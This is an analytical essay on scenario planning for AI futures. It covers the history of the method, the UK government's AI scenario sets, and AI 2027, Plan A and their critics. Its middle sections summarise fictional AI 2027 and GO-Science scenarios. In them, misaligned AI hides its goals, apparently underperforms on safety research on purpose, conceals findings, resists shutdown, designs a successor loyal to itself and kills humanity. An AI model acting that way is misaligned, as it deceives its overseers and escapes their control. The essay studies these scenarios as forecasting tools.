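# Scenario planning for AI futures, and why best-case and worst-case scenarios can both look implausible

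## What scenario planning is and how scenarios are made

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for an uncertain future. Planners write several contrasting scenarios, then ask how a plan or policy would fare in each. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, usually told as a sequence of events. Scenarios written together to cover a range of futures form a scenario set. The method developed in American defence research after the Second World War and spread to oil companies and then to governments. In the 2020s planners began to apply it to artificial intelligence.

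AI scenarios cover an unusually wide range. In some, progress slows within a few years and AI becomes an ordinary office tool. In others, developers build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at all cognitive work, and the result is either great abundance or the loss of human control. The best and worst cases in such a range are called bracketing scenarios, and readers can find both unbelievable. How much that disbelief counts against a scenario depends partly on what its writers were trying to do. Most people who write sets of scenarios are not trying to describe the most likely future, and their methods are not designed to find it.

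### Forecasts, scenarios and the questions behind them

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, and a careful one includes a probability. The most complete kind is a probability distribution, which divides 100% among all possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster is unsure when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. She gives 15% to the years before 2029, 20% to 2029 itself, and 5% to each of the thirteen years from 2030 to 2042. The mode, or most likely year, is 2029. The median, the date AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after, is the end of 2032, because there are many later years, though each is unlikely. Either could serve as a central forecast, a statement of the middle or most likely outcome, even though they are three years apart.

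A scenario need not contain any of these numbers. It describes one sequence of events and how they would connect: chips run short, training slows, investors lose patience, governments stop worrying. Planners usually judge a scenario by its plausibility, meaning how well its events fit together and whether they could happen. Plausibility differs from probability, and a scenario can rate high on one and low on the other.

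Writers use the word "scenario" loosely, though, and some mean a prediction. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, and prescriptive scenarios (academics usually call them "normative") describe how to reach a given target. FoAM's *scenario methods* lists two forms of each kind. Predictive scenarios are either forecasts or what-if scenarios, which give the probable consequences of a specified event. Exploratory scenarios follow either forces outside the planner's control or the effects of the planner's own choices. Prescriptive scenarios reach their target by either preserving the existing system or transforming it.

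Mistaking one kind of scenario for another can lead readers to distrust the work. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, used a computer model called World3 to show where the world was heading if nothing fundamental changed. In *The field of scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo blame much of the later distrust of such work on readers who misunderstood what the projections were for. AI scenarios carry the same risk because different kinds circulate together. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* calls the group's story AI 2027 a "descriptive forecast" and promises a prescriptive successor on how the US government should act during a takeoff in AI capability. Government scenario sets are mostly exploratory. A reader who encounters all three may reasonably wonder which are meant to show what is likely.

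### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, usually gets credit for inventing scenario planning. He was notorious for arguing that a thermonuclear war was possible and that a country could survive one. Nobody had data on such wars, so thinking about them meant imagining how one might unfold. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces the technique from those defence projects into business. Kahn later directed the Hudson Institute, a think tank that began a study of the future of the corporation in December 1969 and recommended scenarios to company planners.

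Scenarios also appealed to corporate planners because a set of stories could include a break in the trend. Their forecasting models just extended recent figures for output, spending and cash flow, and by the end of the 1960s many planners believed that firms had spent millions preparing for futures that would never come. One of Fosbrook's examples is the energy industry, which invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because forecasts showed growth, and ended up with chronic overcapacity.

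A French school arose at about the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) says the French concentrated on what should happen, while the American approach came to attach degrees of likelihood to outcomes. This may slightly oversimplify the American approach, since Kahn himself probably relied less on numbers than the school that came after him. Fosbrook describes scenario planning as a "non-calculative" technique that the Hudson Institute offered as a remedy for overconfident probabilistic forecasting, and Börjeson and colleagues remark that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have refused to call predictive work a scenario.

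The version of scenario planning that most organisations copied came from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In 1965 Shell began using a computer system to plan its cash flow six years ahead. The same year, it assigned a company veteran, Ted Newland, to think about the future at its London headquarters. Shell shut the computer system down in the early 1970s because many commitments ran longer than six years and the system got a lot wrong even within that period, but Newland's operation continued. Pierre Wack, who had run planning at Shell's French subsidiary, joined Newland around 1971, and together they defined the practice that made the company's planners famous after the 1973 oil shock.

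Newland and Wack knew both the American and the French traditions, but they avoided the American habit of assigning probabilities and the French habit of saying what ought to happen. They wanted scenarios to be plausible. Wilkinson and Kupers write that in the early years Wack told his team to consider any scenario they could not show to be implausible by logical reasoning. He later gave up that rule because it let in too many stories to be useful. A great many futures are possible, but an executive will read about only a few, so someone still has to choose among them on grounds other than plausibility.

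Shell chose its scenarios partly for how managers would use them. The team first wrote six or seven at a time. By the mid-1970s three was common, but managers then tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, which turned an exploratory set back into a forecast. From 1989 the norm was two. Shell also generally avoided pairing a good future with a bad one because, in Wilkinson and Kupers's words, "there is nothing to learn in heaven, and no one wants to visit hell." By that standard, readers would learn little from the best-case and worst-case scenarios now common in AI.

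### How the UK government made its AI scenarios

Practitioners have since developed many more techniques. Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations in eight categories. One of the better documented examples in AI is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), from the UK's Government Office for Science. It combines expert workshops with morphological analysis, a procedure that lists the possible states of several variables and rules out combinations that could not exist together. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed. The work fed into the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, though the government did not publish the full report until April 2025.

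The team began by listing 27 factors that were important for the future of AI and hard to predict. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI systems are, who owns and has access to them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and the geopolitical setting.

Each uncertainty then became an axis with two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On the capability axis, the low end was gradual improvement in systems that respond only when called upon, under human oversight. The high end was an early AGI that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals. GO-Science admits that two outcomes per axis are an unrealistic simplification, made to keep the number of combinations manageable. Each end also combines several conditions. "Higher use" means that AI is part of many daily practices, businesses disclose where they use it, government and firms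 consult the public, and public feeling is favourable, though some of these could easily happen without the others.

Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 combinations. To shorten the list, the team checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes for any that were particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair removes the eight combinations that contain it, since each of the other three axes can still take either value. A few such judgements therefore shorten the list quickly, but a single mistaken one can remove up to eight combinations that should have stayed. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts then voted, and the team settled on five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

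The writers then turned the combinations into narratives, restoring some of the gradations that the two-outcome axes had removed. The finished scenarios have scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high), where a high score for access means more open access.

| 2023 axis | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
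| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios were meant to test such action. The report sketches a positive future separately from the five scenarios. In a small study, members of the public who discussed the scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. That finding is hard to interpret because none of the five scenarios was largely benign, although people may well respond to risks more readily in any case.

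### The 2026 update

The state of AI had changed enough that the Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario for *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on 15 June 2026. The update keeps the method and most of the uncertainties, but it separates labour displacement from adoption, so that how widely people use AI no longer determines what happens to jobs. This makes six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. With two extremes each, they would give 64 combinations. The update describes no new count of combinations and no second vote. The office combined the axes using research and expert judgement, then tested the results in workshops and peer review.

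Scores of 1 and 5 on the five-point scale mark the edges of what the authors found plausible for 2030, not absolute limits. Even with a capability score of 1, AI is substantially better than it was in 2026.

The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capabilities. In the first, progress slows, and AI beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, progress continues, and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress takes off, and AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. There are two scenarios for each of the first two trajectories and one for the third.

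| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short, an AI market correction reduces growth for a while, and job losses are mostly limited to junior and routine roles. Open Frontier starts from the same slowdown, but open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, nearly catch up with closed ones. Prices fall, many countries compete, and criminals and hostile states get capable tools that defenders struggle to match.

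The two middle scenarios illustrate the method most clearly because they share a capability score and much of their wording. In both, AI can do most tasks a remote worker could. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and scarce computing power keep humans involved in most work, allied countries agree on safety standards, and unemployment stays steady. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. Holding capability fixed while varying everything else shows a policymaker that even a correct forecast of AI progress would leave most of the outcome undecided.

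In Take-Off, the bleakest scenario, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. They are also misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. During training they acquired hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence. An arms race between the United States and China leads officials to dismiss the warning signs, and the systems already run critical infrastructure.

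### What the procedure selects for

Experts consider likelihood only once in this procedure, when they remove combinations they find particularly implausible. A combination that barely passes this threshold is then treated the same as one that passes easily, and the choice among them depends on how different from one another and how interesting they are. If several of the thirteen combinations left in 2023 had been similar because they were all close to the most likely future, a vote for diversity would have kept at most one of them.

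The 2026 scores show how much the scenarios are built to contrast with one another. Although there are only five scenarios, each of the six axes has a score of 1 in at least one of them and 5 in another. No scenario scores 3 on every axis, or close to it, so none describes a future in which every factor turns out middling, even though that would be a natural candidate for a central forecast. GO-Science describes its scenarios as "stretching" by design, because they are meant to make officials question what they already expect.

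Selecting for contrast also produces combinations that a reader can mistake for findings. In 2026, the only scenario with top capability has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation, so the set seems to tie rapid progress to loss of control. The 2023 set included a future with capability at 5 and safety at 4, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. The update does not argue that such a future has become impossible, but it had room for only five scenarios and included one take-off story, the dangerous one. It also left out the 2023 future in which few people use very capable AI. GO-Science concedes among its limitations that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but it generally assumes in its scenarios that better systems gain more users.

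Augmented Growth is the clearest example of an editorial choice in the set. It was added in the 2026 edition "to help provide a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". That is a good reason to add a scenario, but the addition does not show that the government thought good outcomes had become more likely since 2023.

All ten scenarios are "policy off", meaning that they assume no new action by the UK government. GO-Science wrote the first set this way so that departments could test their own policies against each future, and it kept the rule in 2026. The assumption suits that purpose, but it is false. The 2025 publication calls it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing between now and 2030". Some of the unreality readers sense in these scenarios is therefore deliberate, and GO-Science tells users that they need to suspend disbelief to some extent to get value from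 scenarios.

The office says that its five scenarios overlap and do not cover every possible future, so there is no reason to expect their probabilities to add up to 100%. The real future may mix elements of several scenarios, or begin as one and turn into another. The office also left likelihoods out of the scope of the work, a decision that other practitioners dispute.

The office recommends that users choose a preferred future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, test a policy against all five scenarios, or introduce a sudden shock to see what fails. The Department of Health and Social Care dropped both slowdown scenarios and took high AI capability as its starting assumption, though this does not make a slowdown any less likely. It kept the three scenarios it thought most relevant to its strategy and made them more extreme.

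### Two axes and four boxes

A simpler and better-known technique is to pick the two most critical uncertainties, draw them as crossed axes, and write one story for each of the four boxes. For AI, one axis might be fast or slow progress and the other concentrated or dispersed control. Wilkinson and Kupers say that this grid was never core to Shell's practice, though people often associate it with the company. The association comes from Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and later promoted the grid at a consultancy, the Global Business Network.

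A two-axis grid is useful because anyone can remember four boxes and see how they differ, but every other uncertainty has to follow from the two on the axes or be left out. On a grid of capability against control, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would differ only in how concentrated the industry is, and there would be no separate axis for whether AI replaces workers or whether countries cooperate. The grid also produces four boxes whether or not four coherent futures exist. A planner who finds one corner incoherent must either leave it empty or force a story into it, whereas the GO-Science procedure would have removed it.

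The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, uses the grid to display its scenarios but builds them another way. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The web edition, *The future of AI*, arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control development. Each scenario splits into two endings, for ten in all.

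A single event can lead to different endings. In Plateau, progress has stalled by 2027 and the leading company stakes its future on one huge training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, AI shares crash, and society gets several calm years to absorb cheap and useful tools. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival soon matches the result with an open-weight model, and hackers strip out its safeguards and launch a wave of automated cyberattacks. The successful run leads to the worse outcome for society, which would have been hard to express if the endings had been labelled "best case" and "worst case".

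Nine parameters underlie the two axes, narrowed down from 25 by the Centre for Future Generations. Each is a yes-or-no question defined precisely enough to check. Examples are whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The Centre examined pairs and triplets of answers to discard combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten families. It then revised the stories over several months with advice from 20 outside experts.

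Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, so the reasons for each exclusion matter. The team excluded an escalating AI race between the US and China without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat AI as urgent enough. This is debatable, since states have raced to build weapons that could not improve themselves. The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. The absence of such a future from the ten endings is therefore not evidence about how likely it is.

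The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to examine each path. Yet one of its headline conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". GO-Science also gave its 2023 scenarios no probabilities, but it listed developments it regarded as more certain and included them in the background of all five. Among these were that the leading models would keep improving and that a few companies would probably stay at or near the front. Beliefs about what is probable thus enter a scenario set through the parts that every story shares, where readers comparing the endings are least likely to look for them.

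## Bleak and hopeful AI scenarios, and the objections to each

Officials and think tanks designed the scenario sets above to contrast with one another. In the most widely read AI scenarios, a few authors instead described what they expected, feared or wanted.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows AI development from mid-2025 into the 2030s, at times month by month. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The group says it aims to predict accurately and is not recommending what it describes. It wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and comments from more than 100 readers.

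The group first reached the bleak ending, now called "race". It then wrote a second, called "slowdown", to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

### The race ending

A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets it improve algorithms at 1.5 times the normal pace. Agent-2 triples the normal pace in January 2027, and in February Chinese spies steal it, which keeps China close behind. Agent-3 arrives in March and programs better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, but research goes only four times faster than it would without AI, because computing power still limits how many experiments the company can run. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are doing AI research better than any human, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

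Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trained it to succeed at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check the answer. The model ended up with goals such as continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It reasons in long strings of numbers instead of English, so nobody can read its plans. The safety team has clues but no proof. Agent-4 does better at certain safety research when the team adds random noise to its workings, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. With China two months behind, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

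Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving excellent advice and lobbying well. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. During 2028 the United States and China, each advised by its own AI, set up special economic zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, but the agreement is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs. Most people live very comfortably for a while. In mid-2030, when humans are in the way of further expansion, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

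For events to go this way, AI has to speed up AI research enormously even though computing power grows at its usual pace. Training has to produce hidden goals that the safety team suspects but cannot demonstrate. China has to be close enough that fear of losing outweighs the warnings, and officials have to give the systems real authority. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is uncertain, and they think the progress they describe in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. They also write that if the systems that automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Much of the bleakness therefore depends on developers choosing to move away from English reasoning, which to the writers' knowledge no leading company had done when they published.

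The scenario drew much more attention than the team had expected. Co-author Eli Lifland places the response at around the 90th percentile of his expectations in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it and was worried, according to a report by the Croatian news site tportal, *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Many readers focused on the year in the title, which was the team's most likely year for AGI but earlier than their median forecasts. Lifland was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the team had offered prizes for them.

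### A crash, and an ordinary technology

Some bleak scenarios describe an economic crisis rather than extinction. In February 2026 an investment research firm, Citrini Research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a story told as if by analysts looking back from 2028. In it, AI works as well as investors hoped, and this causes the crisis. Firms replace office workers, those workers spend less, and firms whose sales are falling cut costs by buying more AI. The scenario doesn't depend on misaligned AI or superintelligence, but it assumes that the usual remedies (new kinds of jobs, cheaper goods and government spending) together replace too little of the lost income, or replace it too late.

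Citrini called the piece a scenario and not a prediction, but shares in several software and payments companies fell when markets next opened. One day's prices cannot show how much of that fall the piece caused. Investors could have sold without believing the scenario, since a small increase in the chance of a very bad outcome is enough to lower a share's value.

The best-known undramatic alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. Firms have to reorganise their work before they benefit from a new technology, and regulation and caution slow its use where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI. They use "normal technology" to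 describe today's AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it, purposes that Kokotajlo's group tries to keep separate.

Slow adoption is a strong objection to Citrini's story, which depends on firms everywhere replacing staff within about two years. It is weaker against the first part of AI 2027, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself and uses them on its own research, so it does not need hospitals or banks to change anything. A sceptic of that part has to argue that AI research itself cannot speed up so much, perhaps because experiments take time and computing power. Kokotajlo's group accepts that both limit the pace of research but disagrees with sceptics about how much.

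### The hopeful end: Amodei and the slowdown ending

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines a century of progress within about ten years, above all in biology and medicine. He wanted to show how things might look if everything went right, and he left most of the dangers for other occasions. He therefore assumes that developers keep control of their systems and does not try to show how. He is less sure about politics than about medicine, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace unless people work to make it do so.

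Amodei also tries to sound sober. Kokotajlo and colleagues call his essay commendable, but they note that he avoids "sci-fi baggage" and tells people who expect even faster change to "touch grass". He treats a century of progress in a decade as the moderate position. That position would look extreme to Narayanan and Kapoor but looks cautious to Kokotajlo's group, so the same essay can seem plausible or implausible depending on what the reader already expects.

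The slowdown ending of AI 2027 attempts what Amodei left out. It begins at the same committee meeting as the other ending, but the committee votes 6–4 for slowing down instead of 6–4 against. If two members changed their votes, one ending would become the other.

OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and it brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They isolate older copies and question each one about its past research. The copies can no longer coordinate their stories and start to contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after the team learns that it had mostly worked out how to interpret the inner workings of AI models and had concealed this so that it could shape its successor.

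The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that the staff can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead over China. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the researchers have found a training method that gives Safer-2 the goals they intended. In April they reach superintelligence with Safer-4.

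China's system is still misaligned. In July it secretly offers to betray its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two systems design a Consensus-1 much like the one in the race ending, except that one of its two designers is now on the side of humans.

A lot has to go well for this to work. Agent-4 has to submit to being shut down, and the new training method has to arrive within about three months. The rival companies have to give in without lawsuits. The executives and officials who control the world's most powerful AI must not use it to seize power, though some of them consider it. The safety team does not get the extra time it wants, and even in April 2028, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, it cannot be sure that Safer-4 is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests Safer-4 passed.

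Lifland agreed in the AXRP interview that humanity gets luckier than it should at several points. The group had tried for some time to write an ending in which people could still succeed if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but everything they wrote seemed unrealistic to them. A longer pause would give China the lead unless China paused too, and they could not make the necessary geopolitical assumptions believable.

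This failure is some evidence that good outcomes are hard to reach, but the group also made the task harder by starting the hopeful ending from a crisis it had written for the bleak one. In that crisis, a misaligned system already runs much of the company and a rival is two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that the second ending was more difficult because they were aiming for a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". Someone who began with a treaty in 2025 might have found it easier to write a plausible hopeful ending, but would also have had to explain how the treaty was reached.

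### Plan A

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which begins from an earlier starting point and describes what governments ought to do. It summarizes AI 2027 harshly, as a prediction of either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. On that reading, the slowdown ending of AI 2027 is the concentration of power, since it leaves ten to twenty executives and officials in charge of a superintelligence, and it is hopeful only in comparison with extinction.

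In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The deal makes all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and lets governments see whether anyone is cheating. It also deliberately creates "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear stand-off. Thomas Larsen, the first author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

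The Japanese trade publication ITmedia summarises the scenario's later years in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Most countries join a consortium by 2030, and until 2035 it keeps AI at about the level of the best human experts. By then AI does around 85% of all work, the economy roughly doubles every year, and the US government pays each American a dividend of about $1 million a year. Researchers use the next four years to learn how to train honest AI and to check that they have succeeded. The consortium lets the systems advance further only from 2040, with each generation of AI helping to check the next.

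The group asks readers to judge different parts of this story by different standards. It does not expect governments to adopt the plan, and it says the scenario is not its best guess about the future. In its launch post, it calls the plan only "plausible enough to aim for". But it does intend to predict what would happen if the plan were adopted. The dividend, for example, is a forecast about a world that has signed the treaty.

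Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text but is not listed as an author, describes the division a little differently. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls the plan a wish list in which America "makes only good choices" while every other country behaves naturally and sometimes tries to obstruct it. He also reports Kokotajlo's view that the plan should serve as a minimum standard. A politician who proposes something else should be able to describe where it leads, and voters can ask whether that outcome is at least as good as the plan's.

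This is based on a test that AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, in which the person proposing a policy has to write a detailed, plausible story where it succeeds. According to the group, most AI policy proposals fail because their supporters find the story hard to write or discover side effects they had not admitted to. The group thinks advocates avoid the test because it could make their own proposals look bad, and because applying it to a rival's proposal takes a lot of work for little gain.

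The sturdier slowdown ending that Lifland's team could not write was in effect a proposal that failed this test. The group could not make a long US–Chinese slowdown believable as a forecast. Plan A avoids this obstacle partly by starting earlier and partly by recommending such a slowdown and working out what would follow, rather than predicting it. This is legitimate, but it means that scenario scrutiny mostly tests how a policy would work once governments had adopted it, so a policy that nobody will adopt can still pass.

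### Attacking a link, attacking the premise

Critics of bleak scenarios usually look for a step that would not work. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that doom through biological weapons is "far from the slam-dunk" that AI 2027 describes. The scenario's race ending gives one side extraordinary technology and leaves the other with roughly what it has now. Buterin expects defenders to have AI too, and proposes countermeasures on that basis. He concedes that many of them would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world, but the scenario is set in a future with more advanced technology.

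Kokotajlo answered Buterin in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. Buterin wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, or they learn it too late. So the two disagree only partly about biology. Buterin's case is strong if defenders have trustworthy AI, but if every advanced system is misaligned, defenders would have to rely on the same systems they are trying to stop.

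Lifland takes the reply further. He told AXRP that once misaligned systems are running everything and everyone defers to them, the outcome is "overdetermined", and that the bioweapon was just the mechanism they happened to specify. This is reasonable up to a point, since removing one weapon does not give control back to humans. But it gives up some of what made AI 2027 distinctive. Lifland and his coauthors had written that much of the project's value would be lost if they merely claimed that a superior intelligence would find some way to win. They fall back on that general claim when a critic refutes the specific mechanism, and it is much harder to test.

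The authors are also less certain of the extinction at the end than the story suggests. Lifland puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans at below 50%, because keeping them alive would take very little of its resources, and says that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. ITmedia reports that the Plan A team estimates the probability of human extinction from AI at 10–30%. A reader who finds the final scene hard to believe may be close to the authors' own view, and could still share their fear of the events up to 2029.

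Critics more often reject hopeful scenarios as a whole. Semafor's *View* column says Plan A reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed for the sake of humanity. James Pethokoukis, who writes about economics and technology, argues that one absurd premise is enough to make the whole scenario implausible. Neither objection depends on how inspectors would count chips, because the verification scheme hardly matters if governments will not sign the treaty.

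If Plan A were a prediction, the objection that the treaty is unlikely to be adopted would be decisive, because everything good in the scenario follows from the treaty. The objection is weaker because Plan A is a recommendation. A doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking and describe how his health would improve, even while expecting him to carry on. But the chance of adoption still matters to anyone choosing what to campaign for, since time spent on an unreachable treaty could have gone to something smaller. The group also compares Plan A with four alternatives, so readers do not have to choose between this treaty and nothing.

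Kokotajlo, quoted by tportal, expects the US president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the public debate by then. He is relying on leaders' fear rather than their generosity. Fear is the more believable motive, and governments have signed arms-control treaties out of fear before. But fear does not guarantee this treaty. In AI 2027, a frightened White House holds on to its lead and turns down Chinese offers of a pause.

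A reader's comment under the launch post may make a better objection, because it applies to the part that the group does offer as a prediction. The commenter accepts that politicians might come to see superintelligence as a danger that ties AI to relations with China, but argues that a government that believed this would take over the AI companies, because voters dislike them, the legal powers exist, and a takeover is the simplest promise a candidate could make. Yet Plan A has dozens of private companies developing AI under the treaty. Kokotajlo's group can't easily dismiss the idea as far-fetched, because it imagined a partial nationalisation itself in the slowdown ending.

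Critics can also attack a hopeful scenario by questioning a single step. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), an alternative scenario published on LessWrong, questions whether OpenBrain could simply shut down Agent-4 after learning that it is misaligned, as happens in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. A system that had been planning to take over the company might resist. The alternative also puts two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain, which has a comfortable domestic lead in AI 2027. OpenBrain would then find it harder to pause, even if everyone on the committee wanted to.

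### Unlikely events and refuted stories

Some readers reject a bleak or hopeful scenario just because too many strange things happen in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, replies that a scenario without any unlikely events is itself less likely. Lifland made the same point to AXRP with an example. Suppose that in any month there is a 3% chance of something truly extraordinary. A writer who always picks the most likely development will never include such an event, but the chance that none happens in the sixty months from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%.

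Lifland thinks that AI 2027 probably contains too few wild events. He also sees why a writer would leave them out, because each one is unlikely on its own and gives critics something to attack. His argument shows that a realistic story should contain some surprises, but it does not support any particular surprise or justify choosing surprises that all push towards the same ending.

Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasting, has observed that each side refutes the other's specific story. People who expect disaster find the step where a hopeful scenario would fail, as the LessWrong alternative did with the shutdown of Agent-4, and people who expect things to go well do the same to a disaster scenario, as Buterin did with the bioweapon. Both can be right, because a scenario that detailed is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. Each side may then become more confident in its own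 expectation, even though it has shown only that one version of the other's future will probably not happen.

An objection matters more when it refutes an assumption that many scenarios share. If AI cannot greatly speed up AI research, the race ending, the slowdown ending and the reason for Plan A's treaty all become much weaker. If developers can easily give AI the goals they intend, most bleak scenarios lose their AI takeover, but Citrini's recession could still happen, and a small group could still use obedient systems to take power. Showing that a dozen bioweapons would not kill everyone changes much less, because a scenario's author can replace that scene and keep the rest.

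## Why any detailed story about the future is improbable

Critics can find a weak step in almost any AI scenario because a detailed scenario makes many claims, all of which must hold for the story to come true as written. A conjunction, or a claim that several things are all true, can never be more probable than any one of its parts, so adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. Readers often feel that it does, a tendency psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

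### Multiplying the steps

The chain rule gives the probability of a whole sequence of events. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and a longer sequence adds one factor per event. Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of an event in a world where the earlier events have already happened. The conditions matter because the events in a story help to cause one another. A vote to keep using a suspect AI system may be unlikely in general but quite likely once China is two months behind.

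A story can be improbable even when every step in it is likely. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step were 90% likely, the total would be about 35%. With twenty steps at 80%, it would be about 1%. AI 2027 makes far more than twenty claims. Even a hundred claims that are each 99% likely, given the ones before, have only about a 37% chance of all being true.

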